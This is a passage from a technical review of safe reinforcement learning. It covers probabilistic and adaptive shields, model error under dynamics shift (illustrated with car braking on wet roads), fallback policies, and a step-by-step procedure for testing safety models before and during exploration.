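That last choice means the shield can't prevent a first mistake. If the agent has never seen the tank overflow, its model doesn't include overflows, so the shield lets it open the valve at 99 litres. In an environment with several unrelated dangers, the agent can have at least one accident from each. The shield significantly reduced undesired events during training in the experiments, but it is suitable only where the agent can survive the first one. Otherwise, the designer should write the known dangers into the model beforehand.

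In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer supplies the states and possible transitions, so the agent learns only the transition probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes, the method updates its intervals for these probabilities and rebuilds the shield. The shield permits an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any other whose risk is within one percentage point of that action's risk.

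The robust version has trouble getting started because it can't distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions with little data, and blocks both. The agent therefore never collects the data that would show a safe action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues get around this by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and pick any action at random. In a 20-step episode, there is a 64% chance of at least one such step. Without these random steps, the agent found worse routes in two of the five test environments. A designer who can't accept unshielded steps has to get the data elsewhere.

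Each experiment ran 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities, and an agent without a shield was generally less safe. But the robust shield didn't always produce the safest policy. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, the agent found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data about it. The intervals for that route narrowed while those for better routes stayed wide, so the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route. An optimistic shield let it look for a safer one.

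Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help either. With updates every 250 episodes, the final aircraft policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes, compared with 7.0% for updates every 2,000. In another task, where the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 0.0% of episodes with the frequent updates and 8.2% with the rare ones. The designer has to test the update interval on each system.

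How many steps the shield looks ahead can matter more than how accurate its probabilities are. The table shows how often the final policy was unsafe in the gravity task and in a crossroads task. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, then follows its chosen road for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes, crossroads | Unsafe episodes, gravity | Reward, gravity |
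|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

At the crossroads, a shield that looks 75 steps ahead is no safer than one that looks 6 steps ahead, because neither accounts for enough of the risk before the agent commits itself. In the gravity task, each extension of the lookahead makes the agent safer but reduces its reward. The lookahead should cover at least the longest stretch during which the agent can't reverse a decision.

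Other shields estimate risk by sampling possible futures from a learned model instead of calculating it for every state. These approximate shields can handle larger problems, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that they generally have no guarantees with limited data.

### Adapting to hidden parameters

Sometimes the designer knows the kind of dynamics but doesn't know a few hidden values, such as friction or the robot's mass. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) train a set of basic motion patterns in advance. During a run, the method finds the weighted sum of these patterns that best fits the robot's recent movements and uses it to predict the next state.

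The shield samples several actions from the policy and gives each one the score

$$\text{predicted safety margin} - 2L\Gamma$$

The safety margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. $L$ limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and $\Gamma$ is the current allowance for prediction error. The factor of 2 covers errors in both the robot's predicted position and the obstacle's. With a predicted margin of 0.5 metres and $L = 1$, an action passes if $\Gamma$ is 0.2 and fails if it is 0.3. If no sampled action passes, the shield selects the sampled action with the highest score.

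Adaptive conformal prediction sets $\Gamma$ from past prediction errors, so the shield reacts to a wrong model only after a bad prediction, which may already have caused a collision.

The shield can also skip its check when it is most needed. To save time, it tests the sampled actions only when the robot is close enough to reach danger in one step, and the designer fixes that distance in advance. If low friction lets the robot travel further in one step than the designer expected, the robot can hit an obstacle without triggering the check. The designer should therefore base the distance on the fastest movement possible under any plausible parameters, even though the check will then run more often.

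Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \epsilon(1-\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds $\Gamma$, and $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, allows for situations in which the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta$ at 2%, as in the experiments, and $\epsilon$ at 10%, the bound is 11.8%. Even with $\epsilon$ at zero, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps per 1,000. It also assumes that $\delta$ is correct, which is doubtful just after the dynamics have changed.

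The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks each, such as reaching a goal or pushing an object past obstacles. In training, gravity, friction, mass, damping and inertia varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles. Kwon and colleagues trained three policies per method and ran each for 100 episodes. They combined the shield with a training objective that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. This combination consistently came close to the best trade-off between reward and the share of unsafe steps, even though the six competing methods received the true parameters. Each episode took 5% to 45% longer than with the same learning algorithm alone.

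The pretrained patterns came from a million steps of earlier driving, so they can describe only dynamics that resemble those data. Kwon and colleagues name "false confidence" as a primary risk, because users may trust the shield under conditions the data don't cover. The shield also typically predicts only one or two steps ahead because its errors build up, and it can therefore miss delayed danger like that at the crossroads.

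### Whether a shield makes the learner careless

An agent that never has an accident may never learn to avoid one. This matters if the shield's model is wrong, because the agent then hasn't learned to avoid the accidents the shield fails to prevent.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, what the agent learns depends partly on which action is credited with the reward. Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at 98 litres and the shield keeps it closed. If the agent credits the reward to its own proposal, it learns that proposing to open the valve is fine. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, since the shield will correct the same proposal next time. Alternatively, the agent can be penalized for the blocked proposal, which teaches it about the danger without an accident. Unsafe choices can remain in the final policy even with the penalty, so they conclude that the shield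 has to stay on after training in both cases.

That argument is based on the design, and the experimental evidence is indirect. In Brorholt and colleagues' tests, unshielded agents received a strong penalty for violations but still took more risks, because frequent rewards outweighed the penalty. Having accidents therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent becomes careful. Kwon and colleagues found that a shield worked better with a policy trained to avoid costs than with an ordinary one, which suggests that the policy's own caution adds protection. A more direct test would be to train agents with and without a shield, then compare their violation rates per episode in a simulator with no shield.

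Penalizing the agent for proposing actions that the shield blocks is a sensible default when the designer trusts the model. But if the model is too cautious, the penalty teaches the agent to avoid safe actions, and the agent may keep avoiding them even after someone corrects the shield.

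## When the dynamics change after the model was built

A safety model that was accurate when it was built can become wrong through dynamics shift, for example when tyres wear, a robot picks up a heavier load, or it starts to rain. New readings usually correct a wrong prior in time. After a shift, however, the agent's old readings accurately describe conditions that no longer hold, and the more of them it has, the longer its model keeps making wrong predictions with high confidence.

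### A dry-road model on a wet road

A car that brakes fully from a speed $v$ stops within a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2rg}$$

where $r$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car stops in 6.4 m on a dry road with a friction of 0.8, and in 12.7 m on a wet road with a friction of 0.4. A 7 m gap to an obstacle is enough only if friction is at least 0.73. On the wet road, the car would hit the obstacle at 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h.

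Suppose the safety model estimates friction by averaging all its readings. Its 50 readings from dry roads average 0.8, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.007. The friction needed for a 7 m gap is ten standard deviations below the estimate, so the model assigns almost no risk to that gap.

When it rains, the model treats each reading of 0.4 as another noisy measurement of the same road. With β = 2, it classifies a 7 m gap as safe throughout the first nine wet stops. After 50 wet stops, it still classifies an 8.6 m gap as safe, and its standard deviation has fallen to 0.005. A GP's standard deviation would shrink in the same way.

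Some methods can't correct the errors that arise when the dynamics change. SafeOpt never removes a point from its certified safe set. In the theory behind *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the set of plausible dynamics models includes only those that fit every confidence band so far. If the true dynamics move outside this set, later data can't bring them back in.

### Planning for every plausible model

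One protection against model error is to accept only policies that are safe under every plausible model. Checking every model is usually impossible, so Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a limited number of samples. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a set of possible dynamics models from a GP whose prior mean comes from a simulator or earlier data.
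2. Find the policies whose predicted cost stays below the limit, minus a margin, under every sampled model.
3. Of these, choose the policy with the highest predicted reward that also visits states uncertain enough to be informative. Stop exploring if there is none.
4. Run the policy and update the GP. If a sampled model's prediction now lies outside the confidence band, move it to the nearest edge of the band.

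In simulations of a pendulum and a cart with a pole, the agent used 30 sampled models and stayed within the cost limit in every episode. A version that checked only the GP's mean exceeded the limit on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a real remote-controlled race car. It stayed safe, while checking only the average prediction led to higher collision costs. These results are good evidence for checking several models, but the dynamics didn't change during the experiments, and the car's starting data came from the real car.

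The method assumes an upper bound $B$ on the RKHS norm of the difference between the simulator and reality, so at any point the true dynamics can differ from the prior mean by at most $B$ prior standard deviations. Suppose a simulator assumes a friction of 0.8 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1. A bound of 2 allows friction as low as 0.6. To allow for a wet road with a friction of 0.4, the designer has to choose a bound of at least 4 before it rains.

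A larger bound also requires many more samples. For the proof to hold with probability $1-\delta$, at least one sample must be close to the true dynamics. With $n$ state variables, this takes at least

$$\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-e^{-nB^2/2}\right)}$$

samples, and the full formula has another term that raises the number further. With one state variable and a $\delta$ of 1%, the minimum is 32 samples for a bound of 2 and about 13,700 for a bound of 4. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. However, they observed this without a shift, and a small sample is most likely to miss dynamics far from the simulator's.

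Step 4 can also make the samples too similar after a shift. In the braking example, the confidence band after nine wet stops runs from 0.73 to 0.75. All the samples started above this band, so the algorithm has moved them all to its upper edge. Planning for the worst sample now means assuming a friction of 0.75, the least cautious value in the band. One variant avoids this by drawing a fresh prediction from the current GP at every step, but the safety proof doesn't cover it. The fresh predictions would also be centred on 0.74, far above the true friction of 0.4.

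### When a wrong model is still safe

A model can keep the agent safe even if it excludes the true dynamics. A model that assumes a friction between 0.25 and 0.35 is wrong about the wet road, but it requires a gap of at least 20 m, which is more than enough.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a method called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE). Its model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. From this, SEE calculates the feasible zone, the largest set of states and actions within which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever possible next states occur. The agent explores the zone and, for each state and action there, replaces the set of possible next states with the one it observed. SEE then uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out some possible next states for states and actions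 outside the zone, which enlarges the zone, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

The safety proof assumes that the true next state is always in the predicted set. Yang and colleagues argue that exploration can still be safe when this assumption fails, as long as the worst predicted danger is at least as great as the true danger. (Their sentence says "lower", but their formula states the inequality correctly.) Inside the feasible zone, the model predicts no danger, so the true next state must also be in the zone, even if the model didn't predict that state.

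The agent can check that condition after each step, but it would need to know the true dynamics to check it beforehand. If the car has left the zone, it may be too late to brake. A designer can know in advance that a model is pessimistic enough if changing a quantity in one direction always increases the danger and there is a reliable limit on how far it can go in that direction. For braking, less friction is always worse, so if the designer is sure that friction never falls below 0.3, a model that assumes 0.3 is safe on every road the car will meet.

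Often no single assumption is pessimistic for every action. A model that assumes low friction predicts that the car will turn less for a given steering angle, so the agent steers harder. On a road with better grip, the car may turn too sharply and leave its lane. The designer would have to check each manoeuvre against the lowest and highest plausible friction, and possibly values in between.

SEE also loses its pessimism as it explores. Suppose it starts by treating any friction from 0.3 to 0.9 as possible, which requires a gap of 17 m. After exploring on a dry road, it keeps only 0.8 and permits a gap of 6.4 m. The original range included the friction of a wet road, but the dry readings have ruled it out.

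A designer can prevent this by treating quantities that are unknown but fixed separately from those that can change. Data can narrow the range for a fixed quantity, such as the car's length. For friction, load or wear, the designer should set a range that covers the whole period of use and not let the agent's data narrow it. This is the most reliable protection against a sudden change, because the agent doesn't have to detect the change. However, the agent must always behave as if conditions were at their worst. If the lowest possible friction is 0.4, the car needs a 12.7 m gap even on a dry road, twice what dry-road friction requires.

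Too much pessimism can stop exploration completely. In a simulated task in which the agent controlled an object's position and speed, SEE found the whole feasible zone with the correct Lipschitz constant of 1.73 and with 1.90, but only 1.1% of it with 2.00. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high constant and lowering it until the agent can explore usefully, but never below the true value. The agent's progress doesn't show what the true value is, so this advice is safe only with separate evidence of how low the constant can go.

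SEE had no constraint violations in its three simulated tasks, but none of them tested it with a wrong or changing model. In the position-and-speed task, the starting model was centred on the true dynamics.

### Forgetting old data

If conditions change slowly, the agent can rely on recent data instead of planning for the worst case. The simplest way is to keep only the last few readings. A braking model that averages the last five gives a safe gap of 6.7 m on a dry road, only slightly more than the 6.5 m it would give with 50 readings.

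When it rains, this model rejects a 7 m gap after one wet stop, whereas the model that keeps every reading needs nine. But after that first stop it still averages one wet reading with four dry ones, so it approves a gap of 7.5 m. The shortest approved gap grows with each wet stop and exceeds the necessary 12.7 m only when all five readings are wet. A car that always used the shortest approved gap would collide five times before then.

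Safe optimization of a function that varies over time can use a more gradual version, in which time is another input to the GP. The designer multiplies the usual kernel by a factor such as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|t-t'|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times of two readings, and $\tau$ sets how quickly a reading loses its relevance. The certified safe set must also be able to shrink, so the algorithm can't intersect each new confidence band with all the earlier ones as SafeOpt does.

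In the cosine example, suppose the lengthscale is 1, β is 2 and $\tau$ is 100 trials. An exact reading of 1 at the seed certifies settings up to 0.47 away at first and 0.35 away after five trials. After 12 trials, it no longer certifies the seed itself. A reading of 0.5 no longer certifies its own setting after four trials, because it is closer to the threshold.

The agent therefore must use some trials to repeat old measurements. If each reading stays valid for 11 trials, the agent can keep at most about 11 widely separated regions certified, and fewer if they are near the threshold. A shorter $\tau$ gives more protection but leaves even less time for exploring.

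The designer can also misjudge $\tau$, just as they can misjudge a lengthscale. With a $\tau$ of 100, the modelled change in safety at a given setting from one trial to the next has a standard deviation of about 0.14. A sudden drop from 1 to 0 would be seven standard deviations below the prediction. Gradual forgetting suits tyre wear, but it doesn't protect against a sudden change such as rain.

Forgetting helps only if it covers every part of the safety model. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use both old and recent data in a method called KBSE. It learns a barrier function, which gives low values to starting states and high values to unsafe ones. If the value starts at no more than $\eta$, is at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within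 $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, $\nu = 1$, $c = 0.001$ and 200 steps, the limit is 25%. If a change in the dynamics triples $c$, the limit rises to 65%.

KBSE estimates $c$ from random samples of all the transitions stored during training and adds a margin for error. The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics lie within that margin with a chosen probability. (The printed formula for $c$ uses the state with the smallest value, but the guarantee needs the largest, so implementers should check this.) When the barrier function indicates danger, KBSE fits a simple linear model to the most recent transitions and uses it to find the nearest safe action.

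After the dynamics change, the linear model could adapt quickly, but the estimate used for the warning would not. If the agent has stored 100,000 old transitions and 1,000 new ones, only about 1% of a random sample reflects the new dynamics. KBSE could therefore fail to detect that an action needs correcting, even when its linear model is accurate enough to correct it.

KBSE also permits violations during training, because Majumdar and colleagues wanted it to work on tasks where no policy is completely safe. Across seven simulated tasks, it made between 24 and 105,113 violations during training. Its lower bounds on the probability of staying safe ranged from 57% to 97%. The final policies committed no violations in tests on five of the seven tasks, often with higher rewards than the alternatives. These experiments kept the dynamics fixed, so they don't show whether violations would return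 if the dynamics changed. Because it allows violations during training, the method is unsuitable when a single failure is unacceptable.

### Noticing the change

An agent can keep all its data while conditions are stable and discard the old data once it detects a change. For example, it can raise an alarm when a friction reading falls below 0.65, which is three noise standard deviations below the old average. This gives a false alarm about once in 740 dry stops. A wet reading of 0.4 is eight standard deviations below the average, so it triggers the alarm at once.

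But the agent gets that reading from its first stop on the wet road. If it chose a 7 m gap, the car hits the obstacle just as the alarm goes off. Any method that relies on readings needs at least one from after the change, and a guided explorer tends to take its readings near the edge of what it considers safe.

Small changes take longer to detect and can still be dangerous. If friction drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the car needs 7.3 m to stop. Each stop has only a 16% chance of triggering the alarm, so a car that keeps using 7 m gaps has about six collisions on average before the alarm goes off.

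The agent can detect small changes sooner by averaging its readings in groups of four. With the limit still at three standard deviations (now 0.725), the average delay falls from about six stops to five, and false alarms fall to about one in 3,000 stops. But with this rule the agent can't react until a group is complete, which is too slow for sudden rain. It should therefore use both rules, even though together they give slightly more false alarms than either alone.

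A better way to avoid the first accident is to check for changes in situations where a mistake does no harm. The car can brake briefly on an empty stretch of road before it relies on a short gap. An explorer can repeat a measurement at a seed point with a large safety margin before it tries a new point. Doing this before every trial doubles the number of measurements. Doing it before every tenth trial requires fewer, but up to nine trials may then follow a change before the next check.

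The test must also detect the change that matters. A car may brake normally at low speed but slide on standing water at high speed, so a slow test wouldn't reveal the danger. The designer should list the likely changes and choose a harmless test for each. If a change has no harmless test, the agent has to plan for the worst case.

After an alarm, the agent should stop using the old data to certify actions as safe, but it can keep them because the dry-road model will be useful again if the road dries. The agent should repeat the harmless test before switching back, because another dry road may have a different surface. The adaptive shields described earlier estimate such hidden conditions continuously, but they also need new observations before they can respond.

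### What the fallback policy relies on

When an agent detects that its model may be wrong, it needs a fallback policy that is still safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* gives the clearest evidence on such fallbacks, because its experiments include a change in dynamics. Its algorithm, SOOPER, switches to a safe prior policy under the budget rule described earlier. High uncertainty can trigger the switch only through a penalty added to the predicted cost.

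The researchers trained prior policies on altered dynamics for five simulated tasks, then let the agent continue learning on the true dynamics. They compared SOOPER with three other methods that started from the same prior policies. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks throughout learning, and on each task it performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. These costs were averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

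SOOPER also worked on a real race car after training in a simulator. Over five repeats, it stayed within the limit and roughly doubled the prior policy's reward. This suggests that SOOPER can cope with a moderate gap between training and real conditions.

In all these tests, the dynamics changed before the agent started learning on the true system. The agent then has little data from the new conditions, so its uncertainty can still be high enough to make it cautious. If the dynamics change after hundreds of runs, the model's uncertainty is already low, so the penalty almost disappears. SOOPER also keeps fitting its model to all the data it has collected, including data from before the change.

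Tracking the costs already incurred still offers some protection, because the agent measures them directly. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25, SOOPER must hand over control after at most 25 unsafe steps, ignoring discounting. This helps when each unsafe step causes a little wear, but it can't prevent a crash on the first unsafe step.

A larger uncertainty penalty would trigger the handover earlier, but the penalty used in the proof may be too large in practice. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, β = 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, that penalty is 5,940 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the predicted cost, far more than a budget of 25. A designer would probably have to use a smaller penalty, which the proof doesn't cover.

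The prior policy's safety also depends on a model. The proof requires it to be safe under every model in the starting set. Suppose the designer trained it for friction between 0.6 and 0.9, and it keeps a gap of 9 m. It is safe throughout that range, but it too crashes on the wet road. Handing control to the prior policy helps only if the new conditions are within the range it was built for.

GoSafeOpt, an extension of SafeOpt, relies on its fallback even more. It can try settings outside the certified safe set to reach safe regions that SafeOpt can't. During each trial, it compares the machine's current state with states for which it has a stored safe policy. If a policy has a safety margin of at least 0.6 when started from one of those states, and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the policy can also keep the machine safe from any state within 0.3 of that one. GoSafeOpt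 switches to a stored policy before the machine leaves the region these policies cover.

GoSafeOpt lets the agent take risks without predicting the whole outcome, but its safety margins come from earlier trials. If the machine now carries a heavier load, a margin of 0.6 may have disappeared, and the agent won't detect this until it needs a stored policy to rescue it. GoSafeOpt should therefore stop trying uncertified settings as soon as the agent detects a possible change, and recheck its stored policies under mild conditions.

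The same question applies to every fallback:

| Fallback | What its safety relies on | Whether a change can make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Returning to the seed set | Readings from before the change | Yes, unless the seeds have a large enough margin |
| Learned recovery policy | A cost critic trained on old data | Yes, and the critic may not show it |
| Prior policy from a simulator | The range of dynamics it was trained for | Yes, if the change goes beyond that range |
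| GoSafeOpt's stored policies | Old safety margins and a Lipschitz constant | Yes, until the agent has rechecked them |
| Fixed speed limit | The worst friction the designer allows for | Only if friction falls below that value |

A fallback also needs enough room to work. At 10 m/s on the wet road, with 7 m to the obstacle, no policy can stop the car in time. The rule for handing over control must therefore be based on how the fallback would perform in the worst plausible conditions, not on the current model's estimate.

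A speed limit can provide that room in advance. At 5 m/s, the car can stop within 7 m on any road with a friction coefficient above 0.18. The car takes twice as long to travel the same distance, but the limit doesn't depend on detecting whether the road is wet.

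## Testing the safety model before and during exploration

Every hedge so far depends on a number that someone has to supply, such as a lengthscale, a slope limit or the lowest friction on a road. The agent shouldn't explore the real machine until an assessor has finished all five steps below to find out how wrong these numbers could be.

### Step 1: list the assumptions and where each number came from

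Published guidance covers the overall form of such an assessment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine-learning systems to reinforcement learning. The method produces a safety case, an argument that backs each claim about a system's safety with evidence. For a guided explorer, many of those claims are assumptions of the safety model. A SafeOpt-type explorer needs at least these:

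- The seed set is safe. Who measured it, and in what conditions?
- The noise stays within a stated limit. How many readings support that limit?
- The kernel and lengthscale suit this machine. Did they come from this machine or another one?
- The norm bound or Lipschitz constant is high enough. Does it hold beyond the points already measured?
- The safety function stays the same during exploration. What could change it?

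For a cost critic, the assessor also lists the kinds of failure in the critic's training data, and for a shield, the outcomes that are impossible in the shield's model.

Some numbers will turn out to be guesses. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, reports that many safe explorers use fixed GP settings because wrong settings have caused violations, and that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown function. Other numbers are circular, such as a slope limit estimated from the exploration it is supposed to keep safe. The assessment can continue with a guess, but the assessor should test it over a wide range in step 3.

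### Step 2: measure coverage near the safety boundary

The assessor next compares the model's intervals with held-out readings, which were not used to fit the model. Average coverage over all these readings can hide failures near the safety threshold, where they matter. Suppose the model's 95% intervals contain 99% of 900 readings far from the threshold, but only 60% of 100 readings close to it. Overall coverage is 95.1%, almost exactly the intended 95%.

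*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) addresses this by sorting the held-out data into groups by a chosen variable and testing coverage in each group. For a guided explorer, the most important variable is the predicted distance from the threshold. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) found that violations happened mainly while its agent was probing the edge of the safe set. The assessor should group by predicted safety, not measured safety, because the lowest measured values include many that the model overestimated by chance, and even a correct model would seem to fail in that group.

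Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, groups predictions by the model's estimated uncertainty instead, which reveals whether the model is overconfident when that uncertainty is low. Both checks are worth doing.

Each group needs enough readings for the test to detect a wrong model. With 20 readings and 95% intervals, the threshold for rejection must be four misses to keep the chance of rejecting a correct model at or below 5%. A model whose intervals cover only 85% of values would still pass about two times in three. With 100 readings the threshold is ten misses, and the same model would pass only 6% of the time.

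The direction of the misses matters as well. Valentin checked a year of temperature forecasts. They failed a test for any kind of error because the predicted means were biased, but they passed a test for intervals that were too narrow. Valentin considers passing the second test enough for a safety engineer, but it isn't enough for a guided explorer. If a model overestimates safety everywhere by 0.3 standard deviations, the coverage of its 95% intervals falls only to 94%, but the share of values below the lower edge rises from 2.5% to 4.8%. The agent relies on the lower edge, so the assessor should count the misses below it separately.

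Coverage also doesn't measure how large the misses are. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) divides each error by the predicted standard deviation, which includes measurement noise, and averages the squares of these ratios. The average should be close to 1. For the RBF model that covered only 34% of test points, the figures given earlier suggest a value of nearly 30.

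If the model fails, the designer can widen its intervals and retest it on fresh data. Tonini and colleagues recommend repeating coverage checks periodically but allow the correction to change only between runs.

### Step 3: make the model wrong on purpose

In a simulator, the assessor can measure how large an error the explorer tolerates. The basic test multiplies or divides one assumed value at a time by 2, 3 and 4, and plots the share of runs with a violation against the size of the error. The runs must be as long as the real exploration, as the cosine machine example shows. The lengthscale for this machine should be about 1, and only settings between −1 and 1 are safe. The table gives the first two settings the guided explorer tries.

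| Lengthscale | First trial | True safety | Second trial | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.74 | −0.73 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.44 | −1.32 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.09 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.42 | −0.61 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1.89 | −0.98 | −2 | −1 |

The first trial is unsafe only for lengthscales above 2.1, but the second is unsafe above about 1.25. With a lengthscale of 2, the first reading is safe and fairly close to the prediction's lower edge, but the next trial is the worst possible one. A designer would have to know this machine's lengthscale to within about 25%. If the source found in step 1 doesn't give it that precisely, the explorer needs another hedge.

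Published tests of this kind are usually narrower. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reran an antenna-tuning task with a lengthscale of 4 instead of 1 and reported more exploration but a higher risk of choosing unsafe points. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) changed its slope constants by factors of 2 and 5 in the cautious direction, but an assessor also needs to test less cautious values.

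It may not be obvious which direction of error in a dynamics model is dangerous. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a safety layer on a simulated pendulum whose mass differed from the model's. At 0.7 times the modelled mass, the pendulum swung faster than predicted and the layer intervened on 30% of steps, compared with 5% at 1.3 times the modelled mass. The lighter pendulum remained stable in all 100 episodes, but the 30% is an average over episodes that began near upright and went smoothly and others that began at larger angles and needed constant intervention. The assessor should therefore report results for each starting condition. The same mass errors hardly affected a simulated quadrotor, whose safety margin was 9° rather than the pendulum's 1.9°.

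*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also found that a large error in a shield's model could make the shield either too cautious or unable to detect imminent failure, depending on the error's sign.

Tests should also cover timing errors and noise. Cao and Bansal changed the time step of a robot arm's model from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and fed the model images that were two or four steps old. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) used noise in which very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Under this noise, a classic safe explorer ran unsafe trials, while one whose confidence bounds allowed for it did not. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a modular benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, is a possible starting point for testing learned policies.

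A wrong model doesn't always cause violations. Tokmak and colleagues' explorer stayed safe when they ran it with kernels that didn't match the true function, though they claim no guarantee for that case. Such results show that tolerance for a wrong model varies, so the assessor should measure it for each system. To save runs, the assessor can concentrate on conditions near the point where failures begin. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this for robot policies, but it defines the failure boundary as the conditions in which the policy succeeds half the time. For a safety limit, the assessor should look for the conditions in which the risk first exceeds the permitted level, which happens well before the success rate falls to half.

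### Step 4: run cautious random exploration on the same cases

None of the published experiments described earlier compares a guided explorer that has a wrong safety model with an explorer that takes cautious random steps, so the assessor has to make the comparison. Both explorers should start from the same seed set and have the same number of trials. The assessor should also multiply the random explorer's step size by the same factors used to multiply the guided explorer's lengthscale.

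The result of comparing guided and random exploration can depend on the number of trials. With a lengthscale of 1.5, the guided explorer makes one unsafe trial in its first two on the cosine machine, while a random explorer taking steps of at most 0.5 makes none. Over hundreds of trials, the random explorer's share of unsafe trials approaches one in eight. The comparison should therefore run for as many trials as the planned exploration.

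The number of violations isn't enough to judge by, since an agent that never leaves the seed has none. The assessor should also record how much of the safe region each explorer found and how bad the worst violation was. When Tonini and colleagues ran their water tanks without the safety layer, one level dipped to 44.8% against a lower limit of 45%, which would count the same as an empty tank if only the number of violations were recorded.

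Detecting a small difference between two explorers takes many runs. According to a calculation in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. By the same calculation, distinguishing violations in 5% of runs from violations in 10% takes about 435 runs per explorer. Giving both explorers the same starting conditions and noise can reduce that number.

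The guided explorer should pass only if it meets every limit separately. *ROBOGATE* applies five thresholds this way, including zero collisions, so a robot can't make up for a crash by being fast.

### Step 5: decide in advance what will stop exploration

During exploration, the assessor needs a rule for deciding when the model has been wrong too often. The assessor should write this rule down before exploration starts, because people can explain away almost any single bad reading after they see it.

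The rule should use a signal that responds when the model is wrong. On the slippery patch described earlier, Cao and Bansal also tried disagreement within an ensemble of models. Disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside, because all the models made the same mistake. The prediction error, which is the gap between the predicted and observed state, rose at once. Disagreement did detect a robot arm's sudden jerk, which was unlike anything in the training data, but it missed the delayed images. In a simulated arm task, it also triggered so many alarms that the robot often stalled. The rule should therefore use measured prediction error as its basic signal, with disagreement as a supplement.

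Checking an ordinary significance test after every trial makes a false alarm increasingly likely. Valentin avoids this with a running score. Suppose the model's intervals are supposed to cover 95% of readings, and the assessor wants to detect coverage of 80%. The score starts at 1. Each reading inside the interval multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and each miss multiplies it by 0.20/0.05, or 4. The agent stops when the score reaches 20. If the model is right, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it.

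Three misses in a row at the start are enough to stop the agent, but after 50 readings inside their intervals, it takes nine. A long run of easy readings therefore makes the monitor slower to stop the agent. The assessor can reset the score whenever the agent enters a new region, but each reset adds another chance of a false alarm.

Valentin tested this kind of monitor on a simulated robot that drifted in a way its location model did not include. Within 500 steps, the monitor raised an alarm in none of 20 runs with half the normal drift, 3 of 20 with normal drift, and 9 of 20 with double drift. It raised more alarms when the error was larger, as Valentin intended, but it still missed the largest error in 11 of 20 runs, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model is right.

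A dangerous machine also needs a rule that a single reading can trigger. For example, the agent could stop if a reading is more than three standard deviations below the model's prediction, or if it comes within a set margin of the threshold. The written rule should specify the fallback policy and what evidence would allow exploration to resume.

### What a clean record proves

If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation, then $n$ independent runs all stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance:

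$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent runs without a violation | 95% upper limit on the share of runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

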